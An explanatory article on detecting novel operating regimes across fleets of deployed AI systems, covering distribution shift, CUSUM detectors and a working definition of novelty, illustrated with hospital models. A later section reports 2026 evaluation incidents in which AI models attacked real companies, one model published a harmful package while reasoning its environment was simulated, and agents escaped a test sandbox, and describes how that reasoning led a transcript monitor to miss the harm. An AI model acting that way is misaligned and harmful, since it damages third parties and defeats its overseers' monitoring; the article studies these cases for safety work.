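# Detecting novel operating regimes across fleets of deployed AI systems

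## Deployed models, monitors and distribution shift

A fleet of AI systems is a group of deployed systems that share a model, a developer or an operator. Suppose a company sells one triage model to the emergency departments of 200 hospitals. A nurse enters a new arrival's age, pulse, blood results and main complaint, and the model flags patients who will probably need a hospital bed. The patients, laboratory equipment and staff habits differ between hospitals and change over the years. Detecting a novel operating regime means noticing that some of these hospitals have entered lasting conditions that the developer did not plan for and that match no recorded kind of change. Companies whose chatbots or coding agents run in thousands of offices have the same problem, but hospitals are an easier example to start with because researchers have published figures from real ones.

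Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed one such fleet into the COVID-19 pandemic. All 24 hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first COVID-19 case, the model raised alerts for 9 or 10 percent of patients a day. Over the next four weeks the share rose to 11, 15, 21 and then 23 percent. Alerts per day were 43 percent higher three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it, although the hospitals held 35 percent fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many may have been, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining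 patients were sicker on average.

### What a monitor records

A monitor is software that collects data from a running system and checks them for signs of trouble. A per-system monitor uses data from one hospital, while a fleet monitor combines data or scores from many. For the triage model, either kind could store the inputs (what the nurse typed), the outputs (flag or no flag), internal scores such as the probability behind each flag, and, later, the outcome (whether the patient needed a bed). Monitors of language models and agents also store prompts, replies and logs of each step an agent took.

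Few of these monitors have a published track record. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated it in live production, and 45 contained no formal evaluation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had even a plan for surveillance after release.

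The outcome is the most useful record and the hardest to get. Statisticians call the true answer for a case its label, and labels often arrive late or never. A patient who goes home and gets worse may go to a different hospital a week later, so nobody at the first one learns of the mistake. Treatment can also make labels misleading. Dolin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which extra care prevents a readmission, and the record then looks as if the patient had been at low risk. Hospitals can use a quicker substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but substitutes are noisy and can become outdated.

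For these reasons, many monitors track inputs and outputs instead of using labels. But as Naveed and colleagues point out, a change in outputs does not by itself establish that the model has become less accurate. The rise in sepsis alerts, for example, was obvious, but it could have meant that the model had got worse or that the patients were sicker.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

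Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. For a model that predicts patient outcomes, with inputs X and label Y, P(X) describes how common each kind of patient is, P(Y) how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) how likely an outcome is for a patient with given inputs. Dolin and colleagues use these quantities to distinguish three types of shift.

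In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a retirement community opens near one of the 200 hospitals, and the average age of arriving patients rises by ten years. An 80-year-old with a given pulse and blood results is as likely to need a bed as before. The model may still do worse if its training data included few patients that old.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of patients' features within each outcome group, stays the same. For example, flu spreads in winter and a larger share of arrivals needs a bed. (A real flu season also brings more coughs, so the pure case is an idealisation.) Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of patients who need a bed have a racing pulse, against 10 percent of those who don't. If one arrival in ten needs a bed in summer, a patient with a racing pulse has a 40 percent chance of needing one. If one in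 four does in winter, the chance is 67 percent. A model that still assumes the summer share will send too many people home. An engineer can correct this without retraining by rescaling the model's probabilities by the ratio of the new share to the old.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. For example, under a new guideline doctors treat small blood clots in the lung at home, so some patients who would have been admitted last year no longer are. This type of shift is hard to detect without labels because the triage model computes its output from X alone. If P(X) has not changed, the inputs, scores and flags look the same as before, and only the outcomes differ.

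Some real changes fit more than one of these categories. Dolin and colleagues list a new laboratory test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, as an example of covariate shift, because its results are not comparable with those of the old test. But if a reading of 20 now means something different for the patient's heart, P(Y|X) has also changed, and the case is a mixture under the formulas.

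Authors also disagree about the names. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) groups label shift and concept shift together as "semantic shift", and illustrates label shift with a class that did not exist before. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) recognises only two types, the second of which, concept or semantic shift, covers new classes and any other change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. A disease that no hospital had seen before could therefore count as label shift in one paper and concept shift in the other, so the formulas are a safer guide than the names.

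The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large covariate shift can be harmless or harmful, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. It also cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which correcting for a change in how common a disease is, when the actual change was a covariate shift, could make a model's probabilities less accurate. In the triage fleet, this would mean applying the winter correction to the hospital whose patients had only grown older.

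### Baseline, statistic and threshold

Nearly every detector has a baseline, a statistic and a threshold. The baseline is the record of normal behaviour, for instance the triage model's inputs and flags from its first three months at a hospital. The statistic is a number that measures how far the new data lie from the baseline. It can be as simple as the difference between two averages, or it can be a distance that compares the whole shape of both distributions. If the statistic exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

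Dolin and colleagues describe one way to set the threshold, a permutation test. The analyst computes the distance between the baseline sample and the new sample, then pools the two, splits the cases at random into groups of the original sizes and computes the distance again. Repeating the random split a thousand times shows what distances chance alone produces. If fewer than 5 percent of those distances are at least as large as the original, the analyst declares a shift.

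In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a shift detector that needs no labels on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, for a model that predicts death within two weeks. The detector found differences between academic and community hospitals, and changes in the number of certain blood tests run at one hospital. It found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, although such a change might seem risky. It also found no shift when it compared the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier data, but with a 14-day window moved forward one day at a time, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

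### The cumulative sum

A hospital's data arrive as a stream, one observation after another, and a detector that looks at each day separately throws away most of the evidence. The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, for use in factories: the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its simplest form the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

with S_0 = 0. Here x_t is the observation on day t, and k is an allowance that the detector subtracts every day so that ordinary ups and downs do not pile up. When S_t passes a threshold h, the alarm goes off. For the triage model, let x_t be the share of patients flagged that day, measured in standard deviations above the baseline average, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The numbers below are invented, and the change begins on day 4.

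| Day | x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

No single day's value is extreme enough to trigger an older kind of chart, which raises an alarm when one observation lies more than three standard deviations from the average. The CUSUM crosses its threshold on day 7, three days after the change. This gap is the detection delay.

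With h = 2, the alarm would have come on day 5. But a low threshold also causes false alarms, because any hospital has an occasional run of busy days. The usual measure of this is the average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. For a given detector, raising the threshold increases the average run length but also delays detection.

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*. They simulated a model whose daily performance score fell from 0.86 to 0.83, a drop of 0.6 standard deviations, and monitored it with a two-sided CUSUM, which detects both rises and falls. With an allowance k of 0.6 and an alarm threshold h of 4, the CUSUM took 26.5 days on average to detect the drop and gave a false alarm about once in 404 days. Raising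 h to 5 increased the delay to 37 days and the time between false alarms to 1,251 days. With k = 1 and h = 5, false alarms fell to one in 62,519 days, but the delay grew to 424 days. That setting suited the problem poorly because the allowance was larger than the drop, so even after the change the sum tended to fall back towards zero, and an alarm required a chance run of low scores. One false alarm every 404 days may be tolerable for a single hospital, but 200 hospitals using that setting would together produce one about every two days.

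For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, the allowance k should be half the shift one hopes to catch. This follows from the general form of the CUSUM, given by Halme and Koivunen (2026) in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, which adds up the logarithm of f1(x)/f0(x), where f0 is the distribution before the change and f1 the distribution after it. If the average moves from 0 to μ, that logarithm equals μ(x − μ/2), which is the simple rule with k = μ/2 apart from a change of scale. If f0 and f1 are both known and the observations are independent, no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM.

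Reducing false alarms also adds only a modest delay in that setting. Delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by a measure of how far apart f0 and f1 are. For a shift of half a standard deviation, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten delays detection by about 18 observations.

These assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Prathapan and colleagues note that a hospital first needs a period of normal operation to establish the baseline, and someone has to judge that the period was normal. According to the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the agency's tool starts from an acceptable false-alarm rate, works out the settings, and estimates the detection delay for a shift of a given size, but someone still has to supply that size. If the change is of a new kind, f1 is unknown and the guarantee of the shortest delay no longer applies.

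### Comparing text and actions

A detector can compare pulse rates directly, but engineers must first convert material such as a nurse's free-text notes or the commands a coding agent runs into embeddings. A trained network maps each item to a long list of numbers, so that items with similar meaning tend to end up close together. "Chest tightness since waking" and "pressure behind the breastbone this morning" share no words, yet their embeddings should be close, and a detector can measure the distance between them much as it would between pulse rates. Dolin and colleagues warn that longer lists, which have more dimensions, require more data and can make a test less sensitive.

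Suppose the alarm goes off in one of the 200 hospitals. The developer needs to know whether the cause is the rise that comes every January, a familiar kind of change to a blood test, or conditions that no one has on record. How could anyone detect such unrecorded conditions without knowing beforehand which number will move or by how much? And if a few other hospitals show the same rise, but too faintly to trip their own alarms, what could pooling their data reveal that no single hospital could have found alone?

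## What counts as a novel operating regime

Suppose a nurse at one of the 200 hospitals enters data for a patient who fell through ice and has a body temperature of 24°C and a pulse of 30. The triage model may never have processed a similar case, but one such patient does not put the hospital in a new regime, because the next patient will probably be typical.

Much of the research on unfamiliar data concerns single cases. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists inputs that a driving model might not recognise: a kangaroo, if the training images came from cities; a vehicle with an unusually large bullbar; or a familiar street in unfamiliar light. Any of these can occur once and never again. A regime is a property of many cases, so a detector has to compare distributions. A regime can change even when every input looks ordinary, for instance if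 the share of patients with breathing trouble doubles.

A regime also has to last. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls a distribution stable only if it stays the same for some minimum time. It separates an outlier, one odd example, from a blip, a short run of examples that belong together. Its example of a blip is Cyber Monday, when an online shop's sales briefly look unlike those of most other days. A coach crash would be a blip for an emergency department. Webb and colleagues leave the minimum time open because it differs between fields, but the choice matters. In wind turbine monitoring, duration is critical for telling a fault from a drift, according to *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021).

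### Instances and classes

Suppose a company runs self-driving taxis in ten cities, and its engineers have studied fog in San Francisco. When fog reaches Lisbon, the taxis there record images unlike any they have recorded before. This is a new instance of a known class of shift, because the engineers already know how fog affects a camera and how a car should respond. Then wildfire smoke covers Denver for two weeks. The light turns orange, ash settles on the lenses, and the company has no record of anything similar, so this is the first instance of a new class. If someone records it, smoke in a second city the following summer will be an instance of a known class.

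COVID-19 was a new class in this sense for the 24 hospitals with the sepsis model. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might have started a routine unsuitable for a patient with the virus. Later waves were further instances of the same class, although a new variant could have been another new class.

Machine learning papers also use "class" for a category that a model predicts. Webb and colleagues use "novel class" to mean a new value of the label Y, such as a new web page button whose clicks a model forecasts. A new class of shift can occur without a new label value, as with wildfire smoke, which adds no new kind of road user.

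### A working definition

The literature has no agreed definition of a novel operating regime. The one used here is a working definition, put together from ideas in several fields. Let P_0 be the baseline, let P_1 to P_K be the distributions on record for the known classes of shift, and let Q be the distribution of the new data. Then Q is a novel operating regime if

min over w of D(Q, w_0 P_0 + w_1 P_1 + … + w_K P_K) > ε

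for at least a time T and in at least m systems. The weights w are shares, so none is negative and they add up to 1. D is a distance between distributions, and ε is the tolerance. In words, an analyst finds the blend of recorded conditions that comes closest to the new data, and checks whether the remaining distance is still too large.

Here is an invented example with three types of complaint. D is the total variation distance, the share of patients who would have to move between columns to turn one row into another.

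| | Injury | Breathing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Flu season | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Hospital A now | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Hospital B now | 15% | 35% | 50% |

Hospitals A and B are both 15 percentage points from the baseline, so a detector that measures only this distance cannot tell them apart. But an equal blend of the baseline and flu-season figures matches Hospital A's exactly. The closest blend for Hospital B is also half and half, but it is still 10 points away. With a tolerance of 5 points, only Hospital B counts as a novel regime. Smoke could produce Hospital B's pattern if it caused breathing trouble and kept people indoors, where they had fewer accidents.

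Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, applied a similar principle in a test that ignores any change that a permitted change of context can explain. In their example, a model classifies photographs of animals taken by day and by night. A night batch containing only wolves and owls should not cause an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch should count as drift. They also propose allowing the proportions of known subpopulations to change, but not the data within each, which is close to the blend in the formula. They note that without such a test, engineers often make the detector less sensitive to stop unwanted alarms, and it then misses changes that matter.

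Each part of the definition prevents a particular mistake. Allowing blends of classes keeps every winter from counting as new. Comparing Q with the nearest single class would not be enough, because Hospital A is as far from a pure flu season as from the baseline. The tolerance allows for sampling error. In a sample of 100 patients, the standard error of each share in Hospital A's row is between four and five points, so the observed figures would almost never match a blend exactly, and without a tolerance almost every hospital would count as being in a novel regime. The minimum time excludes brief events such as the coach crash.

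The minimum number of systems, m, excludes local accidents, such as a clerk who starts typing pulse rates into the wrong field. But setting m above 2 also excludes a real regime that has so far reached only two hospitals, and a developer who wants to detect local problems should set m to 1. When m is greater than 1, the cases must also resemble one another. Ten hospitals with ten unrelated faults do not share a regime, and deciding which cases belong together is a clustering problem. If a regime exists only in the joint behaviour of many systems, Q has to describe that behaviour, because each system's data may look normal on its own.

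### New to a system, a fleet or its developers

Climate scientists have had to decide which locations' records count as the baseline. Lotterhos, Láruson and Jiang (2021), in *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean*, described the water at each point of the sea surface by its temperature, acidity and saturation with a mineral that shellfish need. They then looked for the closest match in an earlier period, anywhere in the same hemisphere. Under their projections for 2100, acidic water now typical of the Arctic becomes more common at temperate latitudes. This would be a large change for a temperate shellfish bed, but it is unlikely to count as globally novel because the Arctic already has such water.

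Similarly, conditions can be new to one hospital but already seen elsewhere in the fleet. They can also be new in the sense that the developers did not plan for them. Safety engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed to handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but can still be new to the model, which may not have learned the sign because few training images contained it.

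A fleet's logs may also contain a condition for months before any developer notices it. Conversely, developers may have tested their cars in simulated smoke before any car encountered smoke on the road. Under the working definition, a regime is novel without qualification only if neither the fleet's baseline nor the developers' list of known classes explains it. If only one of them does, one should say whether the regime is new to the fleet or to the developers.

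"Fleet" has two meanings, which Sun and Fink (2025) distinguish in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*. An operator's fleet is the set of machines that one organisation owns and uses for a given purpose, usually under similar conditions. A manufacturer's fleet is the set of similar machines that one company built and that different customers run in different environments, such as gas turbines around the world. Sun and Fink use the manufacturer's meaning because it covers more machines and more varied conditions. The 24 hospitals with the sepsis model belonged to four health systems, so they were part of one manufacturer's fleet but spanned four operators' fleets. A condition that was new to every hospital in one health system could therefore already appear in the manufacturer's records.

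Industrial engineers use "operating condition" in a narrower sense than the working definition of "operating regime". Sun and Fink divide a machine's data into control variables, which operators or a control system set, and sensor measurements, which record how the machine responds. They assume that a change in the control variables does not by itself indicate a fault, so their detector adapts to it. The detector flags a possible fault when it cannot reconstruct the sensor readings from what it has learned of normal behaviour. An operating regime also covers outputs, and it may be harmless or harmful. Sun and Fink warn that a detector that adapts to every new batch of data can learn to treat a fault as normal. A fleet monitor could have the same problem if it added each new pattern to its list of known classes before anyone had examined it.

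### Representation, tolerance and list

Three choices can change whether a hospital's regime counts as novel. The most basic is the representation, meaning what the detector records about each case. Suppose the detector in the example recorded only whether each patient had breathing trouble. The rate would be 20 percent at baseline, 50 percent in flu season, and 35 percent at both Hospital A and Hospital B. Hospital B would then look like an even mix of baseline and flu season, and the data would not show that its regime was new.

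With real models too, a scanner change may be easy to detect in one representation and hard to detect in another. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams. A detector that compared the diagnostic model's outputs found 25 percent of these changes. Detectors that compared embeddings of the images found at least 80 percent, unless the network that made the embeddings was untrained. When the prevalence of disease changed instead, the embedding detectors found fewer than half of the changes on average, and the output detector did much better.

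Changing how data is represented can change which cases some methods flag, even if the new representation loses no information. Many detectors treat a case as anomalous if it lies where the probability density of normal data is low, but density depends on the scale. Stretching part of a scale spreads out the points there and lowers their density, although the cases are the same. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that a suitable invertible transformation can make the density equal everywhere, so that no point stands out, or can reverse the ranking of normal and anomalous points. The total variation distance between two distributions avoids this problem because an invertible transformation leaves it unchanged. However, it is hard to estimate for images or text, and the distances that engineers use between embeddings do depend on the embedding.

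The tolerance is partly a matter of judgement. In the example above, raising it from 5 points to 12 would make Hospital B ordinary. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* counts two environments as equivalent if they are less than 10 percent dissimilar, a threshold chosen so that not every pair would count as different. Lotterhos and colleagues measure distance in standard deviations of a place's year-to-year variation, and call more than two moderate novelty and more than four extreme. Their scale usefully adjusts to local conditions, so the same future climate can be extreme for a place with steady weather and unremarkable for one with large swings. A hospital in a ski resort, where injury numbers vary greatly, might likewise need a wider tolerance than one in a quiet suburb.

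The list of known classes matters as much. If nobody had recorded a flu season, Hospital A would count as novel. A list can also be too broad. Suppose it included one day when every patient had an injury, another when everyone had breathing trouble, and a third when all complaints fell under "other". Some blend of those three days would match any possible row in the table, so no row would count as novel. An analyst can prevent this by leaving brief, extreme events off the list or by limiting their weights.

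### Hard cases

A seasonal peak is novel at most once. If the developer recorded the baseline between June and August, the first January may exceed the tolerance, although developers who trained the model on several years of records would recognise it. After that, flu season is on the list. A severe season still fits if the extra patients resemble earlier flu patients, because the weight on flu can grow.

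Suppose 30 clinics buy a scanner that 100 other clinics in the fleet already use. Alarms from their own monitors would be justified, since the images differ from everything in the local baseline. But operators can explain the change from the fleet's records, so the regime is new to the 30 systems but not to the fleet. The 30 clinics can start with whatever correction worked elsewhere, though they should still check it because their patients may differ.

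A new type of input may leave accuracy unchanged. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group with three sites, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images and the model's outputs picked up the first wave after some delay, but the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients who have a finding above those who do not, stayed about the same. This can still be a novel regime, because the working definition depends on whether conditions are new, not on whether they do harm. The stable AUROC is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because it averaged results for 14 findings. In a related experiment with simulated shifts between hospital sites, such averages changed by less than 3 percent, while the scores for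 single findings were more sensitive.

A model update changes the model while the patients stay the same. Q would not change if it described only the inputs, but an operating regime also includes outputs, so a new version that flags 16 percent of patients where the old one flagged 10 percent can qualify as novel. The developers know the cause and date of the change, but they may not have foreseen its effect. They can check for one by running both versions on the same patients, since any difference must then come from the model. This is better than using the version number as a context in Cobb and Van Looveren's test, which needs baseline data from the same context, because a new version has none at release.

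New combinations of familiar conditions are easy to misjudge. Suppose the taxi company has records of foggy days and clear nights, but none of foggy nights. No blend of those records contains a foggy night, and because headlights reflect off fog, images of foggy nights may resemble neither recorded condition. Under the definition, foggy nights can be novel, provided that the representation captures light and fog together. If the monitor tracked brightness and visibility separately, a blend of the records might match both figures and hide the new combination.

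Slow drift fits the definition worst. Webb and colleagues describe how the pattern of credit card fraud changes while customers receive cards with a new kind of chip, and settles once everyone has one. The distribution is not stable during such a transition, so strictly speaking there is no regime. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients with one complaint falls by half a percentage point each month, while the share with another rises by the same amount. With a fixed baseline and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off after about ten months, on a date determined by the tolerance rather than by any event in the hospital. If engineers replace the baseline every three months, the distance from it never exceeds about 1.5 points and the alarm never goes off. Detecting slow change therefore requires a fixed baseline, even if a second baseline follows the seasons.

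### One score or several kinds of shift

Many detectors reduce each input to a single unfamiliarity score. Operators can use that score to detect that something is wrong and still not know which class of shift is responsible. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested detectors built around a standard set of small photographs on five kinds of unfamiliar image, including butterflies, handwritten digits and photographs with blacked-out pixels. The detectors separated most of these from familiar images, but the scores for the five kinds overlapped heavily. Jaziri and colleagues also proved that, for almost any single score, there are different distributions that produce exactly the same scores as the training data and as each other, so no threshold can separate them.

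Their alternative adds noise to each image at several strengths, removes it with a generative model, and compares the noisy and restored versions in several ways. Trained on labelled examples of each kind, a classifier identified the right kind in 71 percent of cases on the small photographs and 62 percent on a harder set. Combining the scores of existing detectors gave 71 and 34 percent, so it did as well as the new method on the small photographs but not on the harder set. In both cases the classifier could choose only among kinds for which it had examples.

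Roschewitz and colleagues distinguish kinds of shift without labels on the new data. Their method estimates how common the disease is in the new data, resamples the reference images to match, and tests again whether the embeddings differ. If they still do, the images themselves have changed; otherwise, the shift came from a change in disease frequency. This resembles the working definition, in which an analyst adjusts the proportions of known conditions and then examines the remaining difference. With 1,000 images, the method identified 95 percent of pure changes in disease frequency and 85 percent of mixed cases. However, it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and it has no category for unknown kinds of change.

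### Whether classes are more than labels

One might object that a "class of shift" is only a name that people give to a region of the data. Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that no single grouping of a dataset is the true one, because the right grouping depends on its purpose. For example, the division of humanity into men and women is meaningful, but their answers to a survey may not form two separate groups. If Hennig is right, whether the Denver smoke is a new class or an odd kind of fog depends partly on what the people who keep the list of classes use it for.

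Classes still matter because people choose their responses by class, and the wrong response can do harm, such as applying the winter correction at a hospital where the only change is that patients are older. Hennig himself accepts that researchers may divide data for practical purposes whether or not a deeper difference exists. Fog and smoke can share a class if slowing down is the right response to both, but they need separate classes if smoke also requires the company to clean ash off its sensors every hour.

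But on the first day of the smoke, nobody knows which response will work. The engineers have to group the cases by how similar the data look or by suspected cause, and redraw the boundary once they have tried a response.

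## Why new classes of shift matter for safety

When flu season returns to one of the 200 hospitals, the developer of the triage model can look up how the model did last winter and apply the same correction. A new class of shift comes with no such record, and it can reach many hospitals before anyone realises that they share a problem. The case for watching for new classes rests on four claims:

1. Evidence that a system is safe holds for the conditions in which someone tested it.
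2. Engineers build safeguards for the kinds of trouble they already know about.
3. Systems that share a model tend to fail alike.
4. A fleet can repeat the same failure many times before anyone gives it a name.

If all four claims are right, a developer who waits for complaints will often act only after the same thing has gone wrong in many places. But each claim has exceptions, some of them large.

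### What a clean test result covers

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test cases and finds no serious failures. By a standard rule of thumb, the true failure rate is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. The rule assumes that real cases come from the same distribution as the tests. If a new regime makes up 1 percent of real cases and the system fails on half of those, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5 percent, five times the calculated limit. Another 3,000 tests of the old kind with no serious failures would halve that limit without providing any evidence about the new regime.

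In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of how well AI models can break into computers. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, a model has to find a secret piece of text on a simulated network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which the prompt told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, when the internet connection was in fact open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security company that had built the exercises, had noticed the mistake.

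In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly concluding in its written reasoning that its environment was simulated. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

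In September Anthropic followed with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case, from January. It explained that Anthropic's testing had missed the problem because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later simulated those conditions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Any fixed exercise would probably produce a lower figure, because in these runs an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

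Test results arguably do carry over to new conditions, at least in part. Anthropic had already recorded milder forms of the two faults it blames for the incidents, selective reading of evidence and a reckless drive to finish the task. It does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends). Earlier tests had therefore shown what could go wrong under the new conditions, but not how badly. The incidents are also weaker evidence about deployed fleets than about testing, because the usual safeguards against hacking were off in all four and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

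### How separate incidents became one class

The discovery began with a different kind of accident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, found its three cases by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI two days later that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular test.

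Meta confirmed a case on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Willison, 2026), and the company described the model's behaviour as similar to the earlier instances at other companies (Fortune, 2026). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, again during an Irregular test (Kerns, 2026). Each developer had seen only its own runs, but Irregular had worked with all of them and could compare cases much as a fleet monitor would.

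People still drew the boundary of the class in different places. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single exercise and its unlucky choice of company name, although Anthropic's three cases came from three different exercises. OECD's public incident database entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), attributes the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents to one cause, a misconfigured test environment. A letter from the office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treats the accidents as an industry-wide failure to contain models and calls for federal standards. But Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) separates the configuration errors from the Hugging Face case, in which an agent escaped on its own through an unknown vulnerability.

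How broadly to define a class of shift depends on the remedy. Checking invented company names against real websites would prevent only the narrowest version of the problem. Checking for open connections would prevent more, but it would not stop a model that can break out of a closed environment. OpenAI similarly treated a case from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute as separate because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access and the agents had no clear instructions on how they could use it.

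### Safeguards and familiar trouble

The surge of sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals is an older example of a safeguard operating in conditions it wasn't designed for. Wong and colleagues aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case, because the virus arrived at different times and averaging by calendar date would have blurred its effect. They used the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied among smaller ones.

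The University of Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. This relieved the nurses, but it also removed a warning during a wave in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with the virus needed intensive care or died. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, remarks in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. The study only counted alerts, so it is evidence that the safeguard was overloaded, not that its predictions were wrong.

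Anthropic's assessment has more direct evidence about monitors for AI agents. The company ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through two monitors. One, auto mode, checks a coding agent's actions before they run, and Anthropic had not built it for this kind of accident. The other reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like the ones in these incidents.

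| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions auto mode would have blocked | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Actions the later review flagged | about 50% | about 1% | mainly where the model itself described harm |

Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow. The later review missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to rule out harm to anyone. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

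But where a developer can block a broad enough category of behaviour, its safeguards do not have to recognise a new class of shift. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop most hacking attempts, would have blocked all three incidents without any information about mistaken simulations. The AI Security Institute caught its own accidents through a general sign of trouble, unusual data transfers, three days after the tests began. In a security test, however, hacking is the task, so developers switch the classifiers off. Irregular had a similar difficulty with its logs, because most monitoring tools flag permitted attacks along with forbidden ones.

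### Shared models and shared mistakes

Two hospitals that run the same version of a triage model will get the same score for the same patient. Language models usually add some randomness to their output, but copies still have the same weights and so the same weaknesses. In all four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the real company, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the model did not stop.

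Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, where random choice would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers adjusted for shared developers and designs.

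Later measurements point the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law (2026)* reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

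k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

An operator might hope to escape shared errors by using a second company's model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

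p² + ρp(1 − p).

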